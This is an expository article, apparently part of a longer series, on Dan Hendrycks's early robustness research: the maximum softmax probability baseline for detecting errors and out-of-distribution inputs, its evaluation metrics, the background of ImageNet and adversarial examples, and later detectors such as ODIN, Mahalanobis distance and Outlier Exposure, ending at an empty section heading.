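# Dan Hendrycks's early robustness benchmarks: the softmax baseline, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R

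## Image classifiers, distribution shift and what robustness meant before these benchmarks

Dan Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who, between 2016 and 2021, worked with co-authors on a series of tests for image classifiers, which are programs that name what is in a picture. The tests use images that differ from the classifier's training data, such as photographs with artificial fog, drawings, and objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes. The series began with the softmax baseline, a simple method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and continued with three test sets, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. In 2022 Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

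### From pixels to a predicted class

A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (red, green and blue). A classifier is a function with millions of adjustable parameters that turns this grid into one raw score per class. Researchers call each raw score a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative, so a further function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, the probability of that class is

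$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the predicted class is the one with the largest $p_i$. Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives 67% for cat, 24% for dog and 9% for fox. Raise the cat logit from 2 to 4 and the cat probability jumps to 94%.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that because softmax uses an exponential, small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal. An even spread over the classes is therefore uncommon, even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. The probabilities must also sum to one over the listed classes, with no option for "none of these". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the top digit still got an average probability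 of 91%.

To train a classifier, developers run labeled images through it and gradually adjust its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the correct class. Two additions to this process often appear in the robustness literature. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images. Random crops and mirror images were the standard choices in 2016. A mirrored photo of a dog still shows a dog, so the copy needs no new label. Pretraining means training first on a larger dataset and then on the task of interest, in the hope that what the network learned from the larger dataset will help with the task.

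### ImageNet and the "superhuman" claim

ImageNet was often both the larger dataset and the task of interest, which causes some confusion. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes as of August 2014. The classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. ImageNet's builders gathered candidate pictures from image search engines and paid crowd workers to vote on whether each one showed the intended object.

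An annual competition that began in 2010 used a subset of 1,000 ImageNet classes. From 2012 that subset had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organizers withheld. In papers, "ImageNet" without qualification nearly always means these 1,000 classes, also called ImageNet-1k. Researchers use the full collection, called ImageNet-21k, mainly for pretraining.

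Top-1 error, the measure used for Hendrycks's test sets, is the share of images whose predicted class does not match the label. Each image has only one label even when it shows several objects, so a picture labeled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. For this reason, the competition ranked entrants by top-5 error, which allows five guesses per image. One strong network from early 2015 had a top-5 error of 5.71% but a top-1 error of 21.59%.

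The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a University of Toronto team won with AlexNet, a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the error was down to 2.25% by 2017, and the organizers then retired the classification track.

The human error rate that image classifiers were said to have beaten on ImageNet comes from a small experiment. Russakovsky and colleagues had two annotators practice on ImageNet and then label test images, with five guesses per image. One practiced on 500 images, labeled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The other practiced on 100, labeled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a Microsoft Research paper by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), reported 4.94% error for a combination of six networks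 and claimed the first result better than human level. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet with that first, but ResNet reached its 3.57% later the same year. He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

The breakdown of errors supports their caution. About 37% of the better annotator's mistakes were confusions between closely related classes, such as the set's roughly 120 dog breeds. Another 24% came from not realizing that the right class was an option. So a good part of the "superhuman" result comes from comparing the network with one person who had trouble telling similar classes apart and remembering all 1,000 class names.

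GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, failed on different pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 13 of its roughly 100 errors on the same 1,500 images to photo filters that distorted color and contrast, and about 6 to abstract depictions such as paintings, sketches and plush toys. They attributed none of the human's errors to either cause. They guessed that the filter errors would be relatively easy to fix and that abstract depictions might be harder. The counts are tiny, but they point to weaknesses that ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R later measured on a much larger scale. Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University called the field's "superhuman" classifiers "decidedly subhuman" in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), the paper that introduced ImageNet-C.

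### Distribution shift

Both verdicts can be true because an ordinary test score measures only how well a classifier handles more data from the same source as its training data. The competition's organizers collected the validation and test images with the same procedure they had used for the training images. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on, drawn from a distribution $p_0$, and the data it is used on, drawn from another distribution $p^*$.

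What counts as success under distribution shift depends on what has changed. In ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, the classes stay the same and only their appearance differs. A goldfish is still a goldfish in fog, in a blurred photograph or in embroidery, so a right answer exists and accuracy is the natural measure.

Accuracy is meaningless when an object belongs to none of the classifier's classes, because every possible label is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for instance, ran handwritten letters through their digit classifier. The best a system can do with such an input is flag it instead of labeling it, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The name is a little unfortunate, since a foggy photo of a goldfish is also outside the training distribution, even though its class is known. "OOD" often means an unknown class, but not always, so it helps to check which sense an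 author intends.

An input can also be unusual because somebody altered it to cause an error. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a change that a person would hardly notice. Such an image is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast method for making one. It computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the training loss $J$ (a measure of how wrong the network is), then moves every value by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss: $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. On one ImageNet photograph, a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, changed GoogLeNet's classification. They explained that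 the changes are too small to see individually but add up because they all shift the network's score in the same direction. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

The obvious defense is adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network the correct labels for them. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, it cut a network's error on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training resembles data augmentation, except that it uses inputs that would almost never occur by chance instead of changes expected in the test data. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size. This gave almost no protection,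 with error on adversarial images at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. The experiment did not test whether adversarial training protects against fog and blur.

### How "robustness" came to mean the worst case

The two kinds of damage correspond to two different quantities. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its label. Worst-case robustness counts an image as correct only if every allowed change $\delta$, up to some size $b$, leaves the answer correct:

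$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le b}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

Average-case robustness draws a corruption $c$ (fog, blur, camera noise) from a set of common ones, without any regard to the classifier, and asks how often the answer survives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(c(x))=y\}\big]$$

By 2018, vision researchers usually used "robustness" to mean robustness in the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that the literature often treated "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" as interchangeable. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe a "torrent" of work that treats small perturbations as a security problem, citing 70 papers. They trace the focus on small changes to how surprising the original finding by Szegedy and colleagues was. The subject probably also suited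 the way the field works, because the problem can be stated in one line of mathematics and each new defense prompts a new attack, which leads to another paper.

Gilmer and colleagues thought that most of these papers studied "toy games", because real attackers seldom need an invisible change. Someone who wants to get a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, since the viewers know it is pirated and will tolerate the altered picture. A defense against invisible changes does not prevent this. The objection weakens the security argument for studying small perturbations, though Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are other reasons to study them. It also weakens the case for treating worst-case performance as a measure of robustness as a whole.

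Hendrycks had worked on adversarial defenses himself, in a separate paper with Gimpel on detecting adversarial images. Gilmer and colleagues cite that paper as an example of detection that works as long as the attacker has to move first. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many of the existing detectors. Hendrycks and Dietterich later listed the detection paper among adversarial defenses and wrote that new defenses "often quickly succumb to new attacks". This may be why a fixed test set, to which no attacker can adapt, appealed to Hendrycks, but that is a guess about his motive.

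### Two precedents: noisy speech and "Concrete Problems"

Speech recognition researchers, by contrast, worried more about street noise, background chatter and wind than about adversarial audio, Hendrycks and Dietterich observe, because these common disturbances were everywhere and nobody had solved them. The field had shared test sets with noisy audio, and one of the best known, Aurora-2, dates from 2000. For their 2016 paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel took Aurora-2 recordings of places such as airports, restaurants and subways and mixed them into clean speech at 30% volume. A person could still hear the speakers clearly, but the recognizer's error more than doubled. ImageNet-C does much the same with pictures, adding everyday damage to a clean test set and keeping the labels.

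The other precedent was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It set out five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that nobody designed into a system. Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided arguing from scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought led to needless speculation. They wanted problems that researchers could run experiments on with existing systems.

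"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists distribution shift as one of its five problems. Its running example is a cleaning robot that learned its habits in one kind of building and performs badly when it applies them in another. According to the paper, a model given unfamiliar data should often perform well, and should give some sign when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or a person can step in. The paper's main concern is models that fail without giving any sign. It reports that speech recognizers trained on clean audio had transcribed noisy audio wrongly with high confidence, and it proposes a project to build a recognizer whose stated confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented speech.

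Hendrycks and Gimpel posted the first version of their paper on October 7, 2016, about four months after *Concrete Problems*. Their paper cites *Concrete Problems* in its opening lines for the claim that classifiers fail silently, and again for the claim that estimating when a model is wrong matters for AI safety. It addresses the demand for a warning when a model may be wrong, while the three ImageNet test sets mostly address the demand for good performance. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* while at Stanford, later worked with Hendrycks at Berkeley on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Justin Gilmer, who had criticized research on adversarial examples for studying toy games, joined them for ImageNet-R.

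| Year | Work | With | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Softmax baseline | Kevin Gimpel | University of Chicago; Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago |
| 2019 | ImageNet-C | Thomas Dietterich | UC Berkeley; Oregon State University |
| 2019 (conference version 2021) | ImageNet-A | Jacob Steinhardt, Dawn Song and others | UC Berkeley and others |
| 2020 (conference version 2021) | ImageNet-R | Jacob Steinhardt, Dawn Song, Justin Gilmer and others | UC Berkeley, Google and others |
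| 2022 | Founding of the Center for AI Safety | Oliver Zhang | San Francisco |

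## Detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs from the softmax probability

The 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel sets two tasks. In error detection, the detector predicts whether the classifier's answer for an input is wrong, as when a digit classifier reads a sloppy 4 as a 9. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, as this paper uses the term, it looks for any input from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not the input's class appeared in training. In both tasks the detector only has to give a warning, not the right answer.

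### The maximum softmax probability as a score

Their detector uses nothing except the classifier's own output. Run the input through the classifier, convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax, and keep the largest one:

$$s(x) = \max_k\, p(y=k \mid x)$$

This number is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A detector flags every input whose MSP is below a chosen threshold.

In the earlier cat, dog and fox example, the input with logits (4, 1, 0) has an MSP of 0.94. A second input, with logits (2, 1, 0.5), has an MSP of 0.63. With a threshold of 0.8, the system accepts the prediction for the first input and flags the second, even though the predicted class is the same for both.

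A little algebra shows what the score responds to. If $m$ is the top class, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_m}$ gives

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq m} e^{-(z_m - z_j)}}$$

The MSP depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the others. The logits (14, 11, 10) have the same gaps as (4, 1, 0), so they also give an MSP of 0.94. Doubling (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0) doubles the gaps and raises the MSP to 0.997.

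A classifier is a slightly odd choice for OOD detection because it models only $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. The more obvious approach is to model $p(x)$, the probability of the input itself, and flag improbable inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, lists among the softmax baseline paper's findings that $p(y \mid x)$ can be enough. The method is also practical, since anyone who already has a classifier can compute the MSP without further training.

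### AUROC and AUPR

The threshold of 0.8 was arbitrary. A lower one lets more bad answers through, and a higher one flags more good answers, so the best choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Accuracy is also a poor way to compare detectors. The digit classifier in the first version of the paper misread 1.48% of its test images, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right 98.5% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used two measures that cover all thresholds.

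AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each threshold, the curve plots the true positive rate (the share of positive examples that the detector catches) against the false positive rate (the share of negative examples that it wrongly counts as positive). The area equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

Suppose three familiar inputs have MSPs of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, and three unfamiliar ones have 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Of the nine ways to pair a familiar input with an unfamiliar one, the familiar input has the higher MSP in all but one (0.7 against 0.8), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. Random scores would get 50% and perfect ones 100%. In a footnote to the first version, the authors gave a rough grading, which they called debatable: above 90% is excellent, 80–90% good, 70–80% fair, 60–70% poor, and below 60% a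 fail.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive. Here the unfamiliar inputs count as positive, and the detector flags the six inputs one at a time, starting from the lowest MSP. Precision is 100% when it reaches the unfamiliar inputs at 0.4 and 0.6, because everything flagged so far is unfamiliar. By the time it reaches the unfamiliar input at 0.8, it has also flagged the familiar one at 0.7, so precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The average of these three precisions is an AUPR of 92%.

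If familiar inputs become ten times as common, with ten copies each of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, AUROC stays at 89%, because the share of winning pairs has not changed. But the detector now flags ten familiar inputs before it reaches the unfamiliar one at 0.8, so precision there drops to 3 out of 13, and AUPR falls to 74%. The guessing level also falls, because a detector that flags at random has a precision equal to the share of positives, or $P/(P+N)$ for $P$ positives and $N$ negatives. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the same example, in which guessing scores 0.5 when the classes are balanced and 0.09 when negatives outnumber positives ten to one.

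An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without the value that guessing would get, which Hendrycks and Gimpel print next to every result. For error detection in the first version, with errors as the positive class, AUPR was 44% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 64% on CIFAR-100, a set of small color photographs in 100 classes. Guessing would get 1.5% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-100, and AUROC was higher on MNIST, at 98% compared with 86%. AUPR also depends on which class counts as positive, so the paper reports it both ways.

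Their reason for adding AUPR was that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other. Many researchers believe this, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that it is wrong as a general rule. They show that the two measures can be written as

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPR} = 1 - P(\text{negative})\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

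where FPR is the false positive rate and the threshold $t$ runs over the scores of the positive examples. AUROC gives every false alarm the same weight. AUPR divides by the share of inputs above the threshold, which is small at strict thresholds, so false alarms among the highest scores count for more. Imbalance alone does not settle which measure to use. It depends on which mistakes matter.

The paper is mainly concerned with confident errors, which are wrong answers with a high MSP. When errors are the positive class, confident errors get the lowest detector scores, so improving on them raises AUPR the least. AUPR puts the most weight on confident errors when correct answers are the positive class, but random guessing already scores 98.5% on MNIST by that measure, so almost any detector ends up close to 100%. AUROC is probably more useful here, and most of the comparisons below use it.

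### What the tests found

To test error detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel ran a classifier on its ordinary test set and measured how well the MSP distinguished right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100. It fell as the classifiers' error rates rose. Those rates were 1.5%, 5.8% and 25.1%, respectively, in the paper's first version.

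The authors reused existing datasets to test OOD detection. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, earlier work on anomaly detection with deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data. For the CIFAR classifiers, the unfamiliar images were random noise and pictures from SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene. The digit classifier was tested on noise, black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs, typeface letters from notMNIST, and handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of alphabets. Some Omniglot alphabets contain characters that look like digits, according to a comment in *MNIST Softmax Stats*, the code notebook released for the digit experiments. The test uses only 15 alphabets without such characters, since reading the letter O as a zero is hardly a mistake.

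| Classifier trained on | AUROC, own errors | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC, unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97% | Typeface letters | 84% (first version) |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 93% | SUN scenes | 95% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 87% | SUN scenes | 91% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 82% | Product reviews | 95% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 89% | Posts on 5 other subjects | 75% |
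| Reuters news, 40 subjects | 91% | News on 12 other subjects | 95% |
| Words in the *Wall Street Journal* | 96% | Words in tweets | 80% |
| Words in the *Wall Street Journal* | 96% | Words in blogs | 61% |
| English speech (TIMIT) | not tested | Chinese speech | 85% |

The text classifiers were mostly very simple. The one for film reviews represented each word as a list of numbers, averaged the lists across the review, and applied a linear classifier to the result. The MSP still worked, so it does not depend on a large network.

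The detector worked least well when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. For the newsgroup test, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 discussion subjects and held back 5 more from the same dataset, so the writers and style were similar and only the subject was new. AUROC was 75%. It was 61% for a program that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, which was trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on blog posts. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that blog writing is closer to newspaper writing than tweets are, and that the detector has to judge each word separately. Most words in a blog post could just as well have appeared in the *Journal*, so there may have been little to detect. The test counts every word from a blog as unfamiliar, even if the program can label it easily.

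The image tests seem to have compared unfamiliar inputs with only the correctly classified test images, which made OOD detection easier. The first version describes the familiar inputs as the whole test set in one place and as only the correctly classified images in another. *MNIST Softmax Stats* computes both, and the paper's MNIST figures match the runs without the misclassified digits. Leaving those digits out made little difference for MNIST, where AUROC against typeface letters was 83.7% without them and 82.9% with them. It could matter much more for CIFAR-100, where the guessing levels in the first version suggest that misclassified images were also left out. That classifier got a quarter of its test images wrong, and those images had an average MSP of 63%, lower than the 69% for SUN scenes. If the MSP separates the misclassified images from the scenes no better than chance, including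 them would lower the reported AUROC from 80% to about 72%.

That estimate is rough, and the conference version used a better network, which reached 91% on the same pair of datasets. Both tasks still use the same number, so a low MSP may mean that the classifier was given a hard photograph of a familiar object or a kind of object that wasn't in its training data. The difference may not matter if the system sends every doubtful case to a person, but it does matter to a developer deciding whether to collect more photographs or add a class.

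The speech recognizer was a recurrent network, which processes a recording moment by moment, trained on TIMIT, a collection of English sentences. It outputs a sequence of phones (speech sounds), but its training method adds a "blank" symbol that gets high probability at most moments, so the MSP varies little. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore removed the blank symbol's logit before applying the softmax. AUROC was then between 98% and 100% for English speech with each of eight kinds of background noise added, and 85% for Chinese speech. They did not test error detection, because a transcription can be slightly or badly wrong rather than simply right or wrong.

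### A misleading probability that still ranks inputs

High AUROCs seem to conflict with the observation that random noise gets an average probability of 91% from a digit classifier. Read as a statement of confidence, 91% is absurd. The figures in *MNIST Softmax Stats*, from a single trained network, show how both can be true:

| Input to the digit classifier | Average MSP |
|---|---|
| Digits it classified correctly | 99.8% |
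| Typeface letters | 93.8% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 91.7% |
| Black-and-white photographs | 88.4% |
| Handwritten letters | 86.6% |
| Digits it misread | 84.8% |

A score of 91.7% is high, but it is well below the 99.8% average for correctly classified digits. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every MSP in the six-input example were raised to the twentieth power, 0.95 would become 0.36, but the familiar inputs would still have the higher score in 8 of the 9 pairs. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that the MSP alone is a poor measure of confidence, but that comparing it with the MSPs of ordinary inputs is often enough to detect a problem.

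The result is less encouraging for choosing a threshold. On this digit classifier, the average noise image would pass a threshold of 0.9. A developer can set the threshold from familiar data alone, for example so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, but can't know how many unfamiliar inputs will also pass. In the table, misread digits had lower MSPs on average than noise, so a threshold that catches most misreadings may still let a lot of noise through.

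The gap in softmax probability between familiar and unfamiliar inputs also varies from network to network. On random noise, the CIFAR-10 classifier in the first version gave its predicted class an average probability of 98%, and the AUROC for detecting noise was 84%. In the conference version, which used a different classifier but the same detection method, the average probability was 77% and the AUROC was 97%.

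According to a comment in *MNIST Softmax Stats*, detection will fail if the noise is 100 times larger, because that puts too much "energy" into the network, but this case is unrealistic. Detection probably fails because very large pixel values tend to produce very large logits. The gaps between the logits grow, and the MSP approaches 100% whatever the picture contains. Real cameras do not produce such values, so it is reasonable to dismiss the case for images. Still, the failure shows that the method does not guarantee a low score for a strange input. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that strange inputs tended to score lower in the networks they tested, but they did not offer a theory of why this should hold.

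Hendrycks and Gimpel did not claim that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) was the best score to take from the softmax. They also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the softmax probabilities and a uniform distribution over the classes, which uses all of the probabilities instead of only the largest. They report that the two scores generally gave similar results. In the first version of the paper, however, the divergence raised AUROC from 84% to 93% for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from random noise.

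### A detector that reconstructs the input

The paper also describes a second detector, called an abnormality module. It is based on the idea that a network trained to copy familiar inputs will copy unfamiliar ones less accurately.

Hendrycks and Gimpel build it in two rounds of training. In the first, they use only familiar examples to train the classifier together with a decoder, an extra set of layers that learns to rebuild the input from the classifier's internal activations. They then freeze both and add new layers, which work from the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. They train the new layers on clean training examples and deliberately damaged copies to output a score for how normal the input is.

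For the digit classifier, the damaged copies had blur, rotation or added Gaussian noise. Average AUROC over the five unfamiliar datasets rose from 93% with the MSP to 100% with the module. The biggest gain was on typeface letters, from 87% to 100%. This gain is more impressive than the perfect score on Gaussian noise, because the module was trained on digits with added Gaussian noise.

In the speech experiment, the classifier was a plain fully connected network, a type that copes well with noise. It misclassified 29.69% of the short slices of clean speech and 30.43% of the distorted ones. The MSP also barely changed, which made the noise harder to detect. AUROC for restaurant noise was 68%, compared with 98% for the recurrent network, whose transcriptions the noise had made much worse. The MSP seems to detect noise mainly when the noise makes the classifier less accurate.

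The abnormality module does not depend on such confusion. After training on artificial white, pink and brown noise, it scored 95% on restaurant noise and at least 98% on several other real recordings. The score on Chinese speech rose from 79% to 90%, and the average over all nine tests rose from 80% to 97%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that it can be important to know that an input is unusual even when the classifier handles it well. For someone who only wants to catch errors, flagging all the noisy recordings would be a nuisance, because the classifier handled them almost as well as the clean ones. The comparison with the MSP is also uneven, because the module trains on examples of damaged input and the MSP doesn't. The module also has to be built into the classifier from the start, whereas the MSP works on existing classifiers. In the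 paper's first version, Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that the module beat the baseline on only some tasks, although it did better in every comparison they printed.

### An invitation to beat the baseline

In the paper, the abnormality module mainly serves to show that better detectors were possible. Hendrycks and Gimpel listed the "designation of standard tasks and evaluation metrics" as a contribution separate from the MSP. They set out the two tasks, the two measures and a baseline score, and asked other researchers to beat it. They also suggested signs that an input might be unfamiliar, such as an unusually large distance from other examples of its predicted class or an abnormal pattern of activity across the network's layers.

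For fair comparisons, Hendrycks and Gimpel recommend testing new detectors on a variety of tasks and architectures, because results on images may not carry over to text or speech. They propose MNIST, CIFAR, IMDB and tweets as a basic set. They also recommend reporting AUROC and AUPR along with the accuracy of the underlying classifier. Without the accuracy, a useless system can look perfect. If a classifier is always wrong, every input that an error detector flags is an error, so AUPR is 100%.

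Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended that researchers compute the MSP on their own classifier and compare their detector with that. They did not ask anyone to use the same datasets or compare against the numbers in their paper, because machine learning systems keep changing and they thought it "needless" to tie future work to their exact setup. The CIFAR-10 results support this advice. Changing only the network raised the MSP's score against noise from 84% to 97%, so a new detector tested on a newer network could beat the old published number without being any better than the MSP.

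Because of this flexibility, there was no single test set or ranking. Authors could choose which unfamiliar inputs to test on, so two papers could each beat the baseline without anyone knowing which detector was better. Unlike a benchmark such as ImageNet-C, the 2016 paper standardized a procedure but not the images.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's conference version of the paper, dated 2017, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", though Hendrycks co-wrote the survey, so this is partly a claim about his own work. By June 2017, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) had already introduced a detector called ODIN and compared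 it directly with the MSP. Almost ten years after the original paper, *VOLTA* (2026) still calls the MSP "a reference point", and mentions a finding that many detectors that beat it on unfamiliar inputs do worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

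## Whether later detectors beat the softmax baseline

Many later detectors use information that the softmax discards. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the gaps between logits, so a two-class classifier that outputs logits of (10, 9) for one image and (1, 0) for another gives both an MSP of 73%. Yet the first image produced strong evidence for both classes, while the second produced little for either.

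### Scores that use the logits directly

The maximum-logit score is the largest logit before the softmax, so it gives the two images 10 and 1. The energy score adds up the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm:

$$\text{energy}(x) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The energy score is 10.31 for the first image and 1.31 for the second. Many papers negate this score, so that lower energy means a more familiar input. The logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, which is 10 − 10.31 for the first image and 1 − 1.31 for the second. The overall size of the logits cancels, so both images get −0.31.

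The size of the logits helps detection only if familiar inputs tend to produce larger ones. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that images from new classes tend to produce weaker activations inside the network. This pattern, like the one the MSP relies on, has been observed but is not guaranteed.

Hendrycks co-wrote one of the main criticisms of his own baseline. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) argues that the MSP works poorly when a classifier has many similar classes. For example, a classifier might have one class for each of two terrier breeds and a third for trucks. A clear photograph of a terrier might get the logits (10, 10, 0), which give an MSP of only 50% because the two breeds split the probability. An unfamiliar object with the logits (2, 0, 0) gets an MSP of 79%.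 The MSP therefore ranks the object as more familiar than the terrier, while the maximum logit, which is 10 for the terrier and 2 for the object, ranks them correctly.

On Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, switching from the MSP to the maximum logit raised average AUROC over five unfamiliar sets from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of the gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, probably the most realistic of the five tests, it rose only from 61% to 64%. For an ImageNet classifier, AUROC rose by between 2 and 7 points on three sets of real images. On CIFAR-10 the two scores were only 0.14 points apart, so researchers testing on small datasets would have seen little problem with the MSP.

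The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can give one image several labels, since their probabilities need not sum to one. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax to such a classifier for MS-COCO, a dataset of images of everyday scenes, AUROC dropped by 19.6%.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that familiar and unfamiliar images often have similar average logits. If that holds generally, pairs of images whose logits differ by a constant, like (10, 9) and (1, 0), are uncommon. More of the maximum logit's advantage would then come from cases like the terrier, where a second class with a similar logit lowers the MSP.

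### ODIN, feature distances and Outlier Exposure

ODIN, the 2017 detector, keeps the softmax but changes its input in two ways. First it divides every logit by a large number $T$, called the temperature. With $K$ classes and a large $T$, the top probability is approximately

$$\max_k p_k \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. The score now ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average. This fixes the terrier example, where the top logit leads the average by 3.3 for the terrier and 1.3 for the strange object. It does nothing for (10, 9) and (1, 0), which have the same lead of 0.5.

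ODIN then changes the image slightly to raise the top probability, using the same kind of gradient step as an adversarial attack but in the opposite direction. This should raise the probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, moving the two groups further apart.

Other detectors ignore the logits and look one layer earlier, at the list of activations that the network uses to compute them. Researchers call these activations features. The Mahalanobis detector, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, finds the average features $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data and measures how far a new input's features $f(x)$ are from the closest average:

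$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features usually vary, alone and together. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 6 units adds 9 to the squared distance for a feature with a standard deviation of 2, but only 1 for a feature with a standard deviation of 6. The simpler nearest-neighbor detector measures the distance from a new input's features to the closest features among the training images. It needs no assumption about the shape of each class, but it has to store and search the features of all the training images.

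Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks published with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich in 2018, changes the training instead of the score. The classifier trains on its ordinary labeled images and on a second collection of outliers, which belong to none of its classes. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

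where $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $f$ is now the whole classifier, and $u$ is the uniform distribution over the classes. The second term is lowest when a ten-class classifier gives an outlier 10% for every class, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts relative to getting the ordinary labels right. The hope is that low confidence on these outliers will carry over to other unfamiliar images. A developer can then use the MSP as before.

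*AOE* (2026) shows that the uniform target shrinks the differences between logits and makes predictions too soft. It proposes different targets for the outliers but still scores them with the MSP.

### Tests on the same images

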